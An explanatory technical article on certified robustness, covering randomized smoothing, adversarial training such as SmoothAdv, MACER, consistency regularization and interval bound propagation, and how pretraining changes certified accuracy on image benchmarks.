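# Do pretraining and adversarial training raise certified robustness in language models?

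## What is a certified robustness bound?

A certified robustness bound is a mathematical proof that a classifier's answer on a given input will not change if someone alters that input by no more than a stated amount. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Much of the theory was developed for image classifiers, where adversarial training enlarged the proven bounds considerably and pretraining enlarged them somewhat further, mostly for small alterations. It is harder to tell whether the two methods do the same for language models, partly because much of the work on language models measures something weaker than proven robustness.

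An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep image classifiers are vulnerable to such inputs. They altered pictures by an amount hardly visible to a person, choosing each alteration to maximize the network's prediction error, and the network misclassified the results. The same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different data.

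Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate adversarial inputs and used them in training. Adversarial training now usually runs as a loop. The training algorithm searches for a small change to a labelled image that raises the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. It then adjusts the network to do better on the changed image under the original label. Each search has to start afresh because the network has changed since the last one.

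Pretraining means first training a network on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means training it further on the task of interest, usually for much less time. For example, in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

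### Surviving attacks is not a proof

A network's empirical robustness is its accuracy under the attacks its designers have tried. An attack is a search for a small change to the input that makes the network err. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, because there are too many possible changes to try them all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, consists of about 150,000 numbers, any of which can be changed. A network may therefore withstand every attack tried only because the searches were too weak.

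NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a history in this field of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. The usual remedy is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a defence to hold against future attacks as well as existing ones, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient. Even adaptive testing can mislead. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), improved attacks circumvented all thirteen defences studied, although each had already passed an adaptive evaluation. Many academic evaluations of defences for language models rely on non-adaptive attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt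 Injections* (2025).

A certificate guarantees that no attack up to a given size can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas testing shows only that the attacks tried did not work. An input's certified radius is the size of the largest alteration the certificate covers. For images, size is usually measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to flip one value from black to white, or to shift a thousand values by about 8/255 each.

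Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the guarantee is narrower than it sounds. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. It does not establish that the current answer is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input, and even an adversarial example can have a certificate. A classifier that gave the same answer to every input would have certificates everywhere and be useless. An $\ell_2$ certificate of ordinary size also does not cover rotating an image, because rotation changes many pixels at once.

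### Randomized smoothing

Interval bound propagation is one of several ways to obtain a certificate. It passes ranges of values through a network layer by layer to bound the worst output, and its guarantee holds with certainty. But methods of this family constrain the network's architecture and training, and as networks grow, they need much more computation or give looser bounds. Randomized smoothing was the first method to certify networks on full-size ImageNet images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still ranks it as the state of the art because it scales to large networks and works with any architecture.

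The version of randomized smoothing in general use comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It starts with an ordinary network, called the base classifier. To classify an image, one makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the output. This whole voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the base classifier.

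Write $p_A$ for the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a random noisy copy, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every alteration with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes about 1.64. With only two classes, $p_B$ equals $1 - p_A$, and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

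With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two classes, the radius is about 0.42 if 80% of noisy copies get the winning answer, about 0.82 at 95%, and about 1.03 at 98%. Each percentage point adds more to the radius when the share is already high. Going from 80% to 95% adds about 0.4, while going from 95% to 98% adds about 0.2 in only three points.

Why should behaviour under random noise limit what a deliberate attacker can do? Picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. When the attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it and keeps its shape, and if the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Most of the votes must therefore carry over. To find out how many could be lost, Cohen and his co-authors ask which base classifier, among all those with the observed $p_A$, would suffer most from the move. By an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical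 result on statistical tests, the answer is one whose classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length $d$, this worst case still gives the winning answer with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $p_A = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, class $A$ keeps at least 74% of the votes after a move of length 0.5, and at least about 52% after a move of 0.8. The guaranteed share falls to one half at about 0.82, which is the radius the formula gives.

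Earlier proofs for the same kind of smoothing gave smaller radii. This one is tight, meaning that for any longer move, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. Because the formula has to hold for the worst possible classifier, it can greatly underestimate the radius within which a particular network's vote stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the vote is the same everywhere but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a successful attack exists.

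### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, 100 in the original experiments, to guess the most common class. It then draws a new batch of 100,000 copies and counts how many the network assigns to that class. Using the same batch for both steps would tend to overestimate $p_A$.

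The procedure uses the count to compute a confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% probability of exceeding the true value. It puts this estimate into the formula and assigns the remaining probability to the runner-up. If the estimate does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

In the earlier example, 95,000 votes out of 100,000 give a low estimate of about 0.948, and the radius drops from 0.82 to 0.81. With 950 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the low estimate falls to about 0.925 and the radius to 0.72.

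Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the base classifier gives the same answer on all $n$ copies, the true $p_A$ might be slightly below 1, and at a failure rate $\alpha$ one can claim only that $p_A \geq \alpha^{1/n}$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this bound is about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations, so no certified radius can exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$.

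Sampling also makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a single ImageNet picture. Getting an answer without a radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of pictures. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, objects to the thousands of runs per image and considers even a small chance of a false certificate disqualifying where security is critical. An error rate of 0.1% per input hardly matters for comparing training methods.

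### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers compare models by their certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Abstentions count as failures, and so do wrong answers, even those with a large certified radius. A classifier that gives every input the same label therefore gets credit only for the inputs where that label is correct. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

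On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues trained and certified one model for each of four noise levels, with these results (certified accuracy in per cent):

| Noise $\sigma$ | radius 0 | radius 0.25 | radius 0.5 | radius 0.75 | radius 1.0 | radius 1.25 | radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
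| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros result from the sampling ceiling. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the ceiling is about 0.95, so a radius of 1.0 cannot be certified even when all 100,000 votes on an image agree.

In the first column, accuracy falls as the noise rises, because heavy noise removes the detail that distinguishes one class from another. At large radii, the order reverses and higher noise gives higher accuracy. The radius is a multiple of $\sigma$, so with more noise, a model can certify the same radius with less consistent predictions. In the two-class form of the formula, certifying a radius of 0.75 requires a $p_A$ of 99.9% at $\sigma = 0.25$ but only 77% at $\sigma = 1.00$. Because no single noise level is best at every radius, papers often report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, and a row of such figures can describe three or four different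 models.

### What training can change

The theorem holds for any base classifier, trained or untrained, and the radius for a given image depends only on $p_A$, $p_B$ and $\sigma$. Training can therefore enlarge certified bounds only by making the base classifier more consistent on noisy copies of the image, which raises $p_A$. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) likewise states that more consistent predictions under Gaussian noise give a stronger certificate. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$, however good the training.

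High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee that consistency. To a network trained only on clean images, noisy ones at moderate $\sigma$ are unlike anything in its training data. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, one such network classified 97.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 10.1%, about what guessing would give. The basic fix is noise-matched training, in which the base classifier trains on images with the same random noise that certification will use. All the models in the table above were trained this way.

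Cohen and colleagues suspected that better training schemes existed, and one appeared within months. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which trains against attacks on the smoothed classifier, and raised certified accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They kept the certification procedure the same and attribute the improvement entirely to better base classifiers. Text requires different noise and a different measure of the size of a change, because words can't change by fractions. Training can still only improve the votes used for certification, because the proof fixes the rule applied to them.

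## How does adversarial training raise certified bounds on images?

Ordinary adversarial training isn't well suited to raising $p_A$, the winning answer's share of the vote. It searches for an altered image that fools the network once. A smoothed classifier takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of an image, so such an alteration may hardly change the result. SmoothAdv instead searches for the altered image that most reduces the correct answer's share of the vote, and trains the network on noisy copies of that image.

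### Attacking the averaged prediction

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A count of votes has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to an image usually flips no votes at all. Salman and colleagues therefore attack a softened version of the smoothed classifier. Before a network picks a class, it computes a probability for each one. Write $F(x)_y$ for the probability it gives the correct class $y$ on image $x$. The softened version averages this probability over the Gaussian noise $\delta$ instead of counting votes. The attack looks for the image $\hat{x}$, within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, on which the average is lowest:

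$$\hat{x} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \leq \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big]\Big).$$

The softening is only there to help the search. Certification after training still counts votes in the usual way.

Cohen and colleagues had already suggested a similar-looking attack, with the logarithm inside the average:

$$\underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \leq \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[-\log F(x'+\delta)_y\big].$$

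This version averages the loss on the individual copies, and Cohen and colleagues found that attacks of this kind did not work well. A made-up case with two classes shows why. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered images, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On $x_1$, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine noisy copies out of ten and 0.0001 on the tenth. On $x_2$, it gives the correct class 0.45 on every copy. The average loss is higher on $x_1$ (1.02 against 0.80) because the logarithm weighs a single confident mistake very heavily, so the attacker chooses $x_1$. But the correct class still wins 90% of the votes on $x_1$, while it loses every vote on $x_2$. Taking the logarithm after averaging the probabilities gives a loss of 0.21 on $x_1$ and 0.80 on $x_2$, so the attacker chooses $x_2$, the image that changes the outcome.

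Nobody can average over all possible noise, so the attack draws $m$ noise samples and uses the gradient of

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(x'+\delta_i)_y\Big).$$

This estimate is biased because the logarithm of a sample average does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true average. It converges to the right value as $m$ grows. When Salman and colleagues attacked the models of Cohen and colleagues, the attack with a single noise sample was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. More samples made it stronger, up to about 128. They also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradients of the network, but it produced a weak attack. They suspect that this is because the estimates vary too much between sets of samples.

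### The training loop

For each training image, the algorithm draws $m$ new noise samples and then takes $T$ attack steps, starting from the clean image. Each step uses the same $m$ samples to estimate the gradient, moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps it within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The algorithm then adds the same samples to the adversarial image and updates the network on the resulting copies, using the original label.

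Salman and colleagues reuse the noise because they expect it to stabilize the attack. With fresh noise, each step of the attack would try to increase a slightly different loss. Reuse also means that the network trains on the same noisy copies that the attack used. They introduce the attack gradually, raising $\epsilon$ from zero to its full value during the first ten passes through the training data.

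With ten attack steps and eight noise samples, the attack needs 80 gradient computations per image before the network trains on it, whereas noise-matched training needs none of these. To limit computation, the experiments used at most eight noise samples in training, far fewer than the strongest attacks need.

A second proof of the radius formula, which Salman and colleagues give in an appendix, helps explain why training on a shifted image should raise $p_A$ on the original. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier answers correctly on a noisy copy of $x$. The proof shows that $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ cannot change by more than the distance the image moves. In the two-class form of the formula, this quantity is the certified radius, so an image with a radius of 1.0 still has a radius of at least 0.6 after any move of length 0.4. The attack searches for the point near the original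 where the quantity is lowest. If training raises that minimum, the quantity at the original image must be at least as high as the new minimum, because the original lies in the same neighbourhood.

Noise-matched training also raises $p_A$, but probably by less and less as training goes on. Once the network classifies most noisy copies of an image correctly, the loss on that image is small, so further training on it changes the network little. The attack moves the image to a point where the vote is closer, which makes the loss large again.

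### The gains reported in 2019

Salman and colleagues used the same network architectures as Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these certified accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | radius 0.25 | radius 0.5 | radius 0.75 | radius 1.0 | radius 1.25 | radius 1.5 | radius 1.75 | radius 2.0 | radius 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-matched (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
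| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 24 | 18 | 16 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. These were the best published $\ell_2$ certificates at the time. They no longer are, but they remain the clearest demonstration that adversarial training can enlarge proven bounds. The same paper raised some of the CIFAR-10 figures further with pretraining and unlabelled images.

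Each entry in the SmoothAdv row is the best result at that radius from a grid of four noise levels, four values of $\epsilon$, four numbers of noise samples, two attack algorithms and five numbers of attack steps, up to 640 combinations in all, and no single network achieved every entry. Cohen and colleagues had four models to choose from. Choosing from more models produces higher maxima even if the training method is no better, so it matters how much of the gain remains without the search.

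A single fixed SmoothAdv configuration achieves most of the gain, at least at moderate radii. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) reported results for one such configuration separately from the best model found by the search. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 1.0, noise-matched training certified 22.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, the fixed configuration 33.6%, and the best searched model 37.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 65.7% with noise-matched training, 64.4% with the fixed configuration, and 53.1% with the searched model.

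At small radii, part of the improvement comes from using less noise. At radius 0.25, the best SmoothAdv model used noise of $\sigma = 0.12$ and classified 85% of clean images correctly, while the best noise-matched model used $\sigma = 0.25$ and classified 77% correctly. Certifying that radius requires a $p_A$ of about 98% at the lower noise level but only 84% at the higher one. A more consistent network can meet the stricter requirement on more images, so it can use the lower noise level, which hides less image detail.

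SmoothAdv made classifiers more robust, not just easier to certify. Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-matched models directly and found that their accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv models. This shows a real difference in robustness because accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, while certified accuracy can only understate it, aside from sampling errors.

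### Which parts of the method matter?

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with two simpler recipes. Both attacked the base classifier in the ordinary way, but one trained on the adversarial image without noise and the other added noise to it before training. SmoothAdv certified noticeably more images than either across the radii they tested. A network that never sees noise in training tends to have a low $p_A$. Adding noise after the attack helps raise $p_A$, but the attack searches for a weak point of the network on one exact image, and the noise then moves the image somewhere else.

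All the SmoothAdv models in this comparison used a single noise sample, which makes the two objectives above identical because there is nothing to average. Their advantage over the second recipe must therefore come from running the attack on the noisy copy itself, not from the position of the logarithm. Averaging also seems to help, because models trained with more noise samples tended to have higher certified accuracy.

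The size of the attack during training has a large effect on the shape of the results. The following CIFAR-10 models all used $\sigma = 0.5$, four attack steps and one noise sample (certified accuracy in per cent):

| Training | radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-matched | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| SmoothAdv, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 65 | 47 | 29 | 16 | 9 |
| SmoothAdv, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 62 | 48 | 29 | 19 | 14 |
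| SmoothAdv, $\epsilon = 1.0$ | 56 | 44 | 34 | 23 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv, $\epsilon = 2.0$ | 47 | 41 | 34 | 27 | 24 |

A larger $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. An image counts at radius 0 if its $p_A$ is above one half, but at radius 1.75 it needs about 99.98%. The model trained with $\epsilon = 2.0$ gets 47% of the images right, and about half of those reach the higher threshold. The noise-matched model gets 65% right, but only about one in thirteen of those reach it. Heavy adversarial training thus seems to lose borderline images while making the model nearly certain on easier ones. These figures come from an attack that looks for the nearest image that fools the classifier. With the more common attack, which looks for the worst image within a fixed distance, the pattern was the same but weaker in models with one noise sample. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.25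 to 2.0 increased their certified accuracy at radius 1.5 only from 12% to 17%.

Abstentions, which usually mean that the votes are scattered or nearly tied, also fell. Among the models that did best at radius 0.25, the abstention rate was 8.0% with noise-matched training and 1.7% with SmoothAdv. This comparison overstates the benefit of SmoothAdv, because its model used half as much noise, and less noise alone makes votes more consistent. The comparison at radius 2.25, where both models had to use $\sigma = 1.0$, is better evidence that the training raised $p_A$ on hard images too. The rate there still fell from 29.5% to 13.2%.

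### Raising the vote without attacks

If a certificate depends only on the vote, an attack is just one way to improve it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius directly into the training loss. They use the same softened classifier as SmoothAdv, because its radius has a usable gradient. For each image the loss has two parts. One is the ordinary classification loss on the averaged prediction. The other applies only to images that the softened classifier gets right:

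$$\lambda \cdot \max\{r_0 - R(x),\, 0\},$$

where $R(x)$ is the softened certified radius, $r_0$ is a target, and $\lambda$ sets how much the radius matters relative to accuracy. The penalty stops once an image reaches the target. This keeps training stable, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1, and rewarding ever larger radii would produce enormous gradients. The settings in the experiments correspond to a target of $4\sigma$, just above the $3.8\sigma$ that sampling allows anyone to certify.

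To compare whole models, Zhai and colleagues use the average certified radius, which is the mean over all test images with wrong answers counted as zero. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, they report an average of 0.726 for MACER and 0.709 for the best SmoothAdv model they could find. MACER's accuracy was higher on clean images (66% against 50%), level with SmoothAdv's at radius 1.0, and lower at radius 1.5 (19% against 29%). On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, MACER trained in 118 hours and averaged 0.544, while SmoothAdv took 193 hours and averaged 0.528.

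MACER's advantage in average radius disappeared when Jeong and Shin evaluated the released CIFAR-10 models on the full test set. They got lower figures for MACER than originally reported, which they traced to the original evaluation's use of only 500 test images. On the full set at $\sigma = 0.5$, MACER's average radius was 0.691 and the best SmoothAdv model's was 0.717. SmoothAdv also had the larger average radius at the other two noise levels. Jeong and Shin did confirm that MACER takes less time to train.

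Their own method, consistency regularization, is simpler still. It starts from noise-matched training and adds a penalty whenever the predictions on noisy copies of the same image differ from their mean $\hat{F}(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\, \hat{F}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Its first use rewards correct answers. Its second use rewards agreement among the noisy copies and a confident average prediction, so the network cannot minimize it by giving every class the same probability on every copy. Two noisy copies per image are enough in practice. If every copy gets the same answer, $p_A$ is 1 whether or not the answer is right, so a high $\lambda$ can favor agreement at the expense of accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jeong and Shin found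 that a large enough $\lambda$ often produced a classifier with the maximum certified radius on any input but accuracy no better than chance.

Their CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$ put the methods side by side, on the full test set:

| Training | Average certified radius | radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-matched | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed configuration | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
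| SmoothAdv, best of search | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| Consistency, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.725 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 |
| Consistency, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.737 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |

Training took 4.6 hours with matched noise alone, 8.7 with the consistency penalty, 14.1 with MACER and 23.1 with the best SmoothAdv configuration. The SmoothAdv figure excludes the time spent finding that configuration, which matters because good SmoothAdv settings don't transfer reliably. When Jeong and Shin applied the best settings for one architecture to two others, the average radius was slightly lower than with the fixed configuration. A few runs in the original SmoothAdv grid failed altogether. They certified about 10% of CIFAR-10 images at every radius the noise level allows, which a network could match by giving every image the same one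 of the ten labels.

Training on attacks still has some advantage when the noise is heavy or the dataset is large. At $\sigma = 1.0$ on CIFAR-10, the best SmoothAdv model had an average radius of 0.785, compared with 0.742 for consistency regularization, and adding the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv gave 0.799. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv led by 0.825 to 0.809 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and by 1.040 to 1.008 at $\sigma = 1.0$. These numbers come from the paper that proposed consistency regularization, so bias in favour of SmoothAdv is unlikely.

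### Mixing adversarial and interval losses

Adversarial training on its own does much worse with deterministic certificates, where the proof has to follow the network's internal computations instead of sampling its answers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one way to construct such a proof. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of these methods, illustrates it with a tiny network whose output is $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final output, which therefore can't be negative for any permitted input. To certify a classifier, one bounds the margin by which the correct class beats each of the others and checks that it stays positive.

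Interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. If a network subtracts $x_1$ from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final range can be too wide to prove robustness, even when the network is robust.

Training can use either of two substitutes for the true worst-case loss, which is too hard to compute. An attack finds one bad input, so the loss on that input is at most the worst-case loss. IBP gives a loss that is at least as large as the worst case. As De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, write it:

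$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Minimizing the adversarial loss produces networks that resist attacks but have wide intervals. Minimizing the IBP loss narrows the intervals, at a high price in accuracy, because the network has to guard against outputs that no real input could cause. De Palma and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two, called MTL-IBP:

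$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial training, and $\alpha = 1$ gives pure IBP training. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from one extreme to the other. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the particular formula, and several expressive losses did about equally well in their experiments. Choosing $\alpha$ to bring the loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give a better balance of accuracy and robustness. The weight has to suit the program that will later search for a proof, and a less precise program needs a larger $\alpha$.

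Mao and colleagues trained all these methods on the same architecture and tuned each of them carefully. On CIFAR-10, with every pixel value free to change by up to 2/255, they obtained (in per cent):

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |

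The adversarially trained network had the best accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy was reported as zero. That figure is extrapolated from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. It doesn't mean that the network is fragile. But combining some adversarial loss with enough IBP loss to keep the network's robustness provable raised certified accuracy by more than eight points over IBP alone.

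That gain is smaller than previously reported. MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP was more than ten points, but it shrank by about two points when Mao and colleagues tuned IBP as carefully as MTL-IBP. The gain also depends on how much the image is altered. With changes of up to 8/255, the adversarial loss barely affected certified accuracy, which was 35.28% for IBP and 35.41% for MTL-IBP, but it raised accuracy on clean images from 48.51% to 54.28%.

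## How much does pretraining add, and where does the gain stop?

Salman and colleagues found that pretraining raised the certified accuracy of SmoothAdv models on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but made no difference at radius 1.0. They took the idea from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), which reported that pretraining helps CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers withstand attacks. That earlier result was about empirical robustness, not proven bounds.

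### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and used them to train 16 ResNet-110s (a standard image network with 110 layers), one for each combination of four noise levels and four attack sizes $\epsilon$. Each network trained for 150 passes through the data, using SmoothAdv from the start, so it saw only noisy, adversarially altered images.

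They then replaced each network's final layer, which chooses among the thousand ImageNet classes, with a randomly initialized one for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for another 30 passes, again using SmoothAdv with the same $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$. The experiment therefore measures adversarial pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what ordinary pretraining on clean photographs would have added.

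They also tried adding half a million unlabelled images, following Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 guesses a label for each of these images. The robust network then trains on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 labels and guessed ones, and some runs gave the guessed labels less weight. A last set of models started from the pretrained networks and used the unlabelled images during fine-tuning. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

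| Training | radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| + pretraining | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 16 |
| + unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 17 |
| + both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 16 |

Pretraining added seven points at radius 0.25, four at 0.5 and 0.75, nothing at 1.0, and at most one point at the radii between 1.0 and 2.25. The unlabelled images did about as well, with perhaps a slight advantage at 1.0. I don't put much weight on differences of one or two points here, because each entry is the best of many models and the test set of 10,000 images has a sampling error of up to half a point.

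Each of the two sources of data alone raises certified accuracy at radius 0.25 by seven points, from 73% to 80%. Using both raises it to 81%, compared with 87% if the gains were additive. Perhaps both mainly add variety to the training images, and a network that already has enough variety gains little from more.

A bigger search for good settings can't explain the gain from pretraining, because Salman and colleagues chose the pretrained entries from at most 320 fine-tuned models, compared with up to 640 models for SmoothAdv alone. The size of the total improvement is a little uncertain. They report that SmoothAdv with both kinds of extra data improved on earlier work by up to 22 points, but the largest difference in their table is 20 (for example, 81% against 61% at radius 0.25). Rounding to whole numbers could account for at most one point of this discrepancy.

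Extra data probably also explains their best result for changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 picture, such a change has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $2\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.435$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate with that radius covers it. Their best model certified 68.2% of test images against these changes, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues. SmoothAdv alone certified 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, so 68.2% at 0.435 would be hard to reach without extra data.

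### Why the gain might stop

Salman and colleagues don't explain why pretraining stops helping, but their results on clean images suggest a reason. Among the models that did best at radius 0.25, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 85% to 90%. Among those that did best at radius 1.25, it raised clean accuracy only from 53% to 54%. So at large radii, the pretrained networks were barely more accurate even without certification.

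Large radii require heavy noise because of the sampling limit, and every model in the 1.0 column must use at least $\sigma = 0.5$. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture, that much noise hides most of the fine detail, and a network that learned to recognize fur or feathers from ImageNet can't use that knowledge if they are no longer visible. Pretraining did make the votes slightly more decisive. For the models that did best at radius 2.25, the abstention rate fell from 13.2% to 10.4%, but certified accuracy stayed at 16%.

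The experiment includes results for noise-matched training alone, SmoothAdv alone, and SmoothAdv with pretraining, but not for noise-matched training with pretraining. Without that last result, we can't tell how pretraining and adversarial training interact. Pretraining adds seven points to SmoothAdv at radius 0.25, but it might add more or less without the attacks.

### Pretraining without attacks

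Qiu and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with matched noise, either from scratch or after pretraining on small ImageNet pictures with the same noise, and never used adversarial examples. They used a ResNet-152 with layer normalization, whereas most work on smoothing uses ResNets with batch normalization. Their results from scratch are still close to those of Cohen and colleagues (59.3% against 61% at radius 0.25, and 20.8% against 22% at radius 1.0), so the larger network alone doesn't seem to have changed much.

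At radius 0.25, pretraining raised certified accuracy from 59.3% to 78.6% at $\sigma = 0.25$, from 49.0% to 62.3% at $\sigma = 0.5$, and from 39.1% to 42.1% at $\sigma = 1.0$. The gain shrank as the noise increased, which fits the explanation above because only the noise differs between these comparisons.

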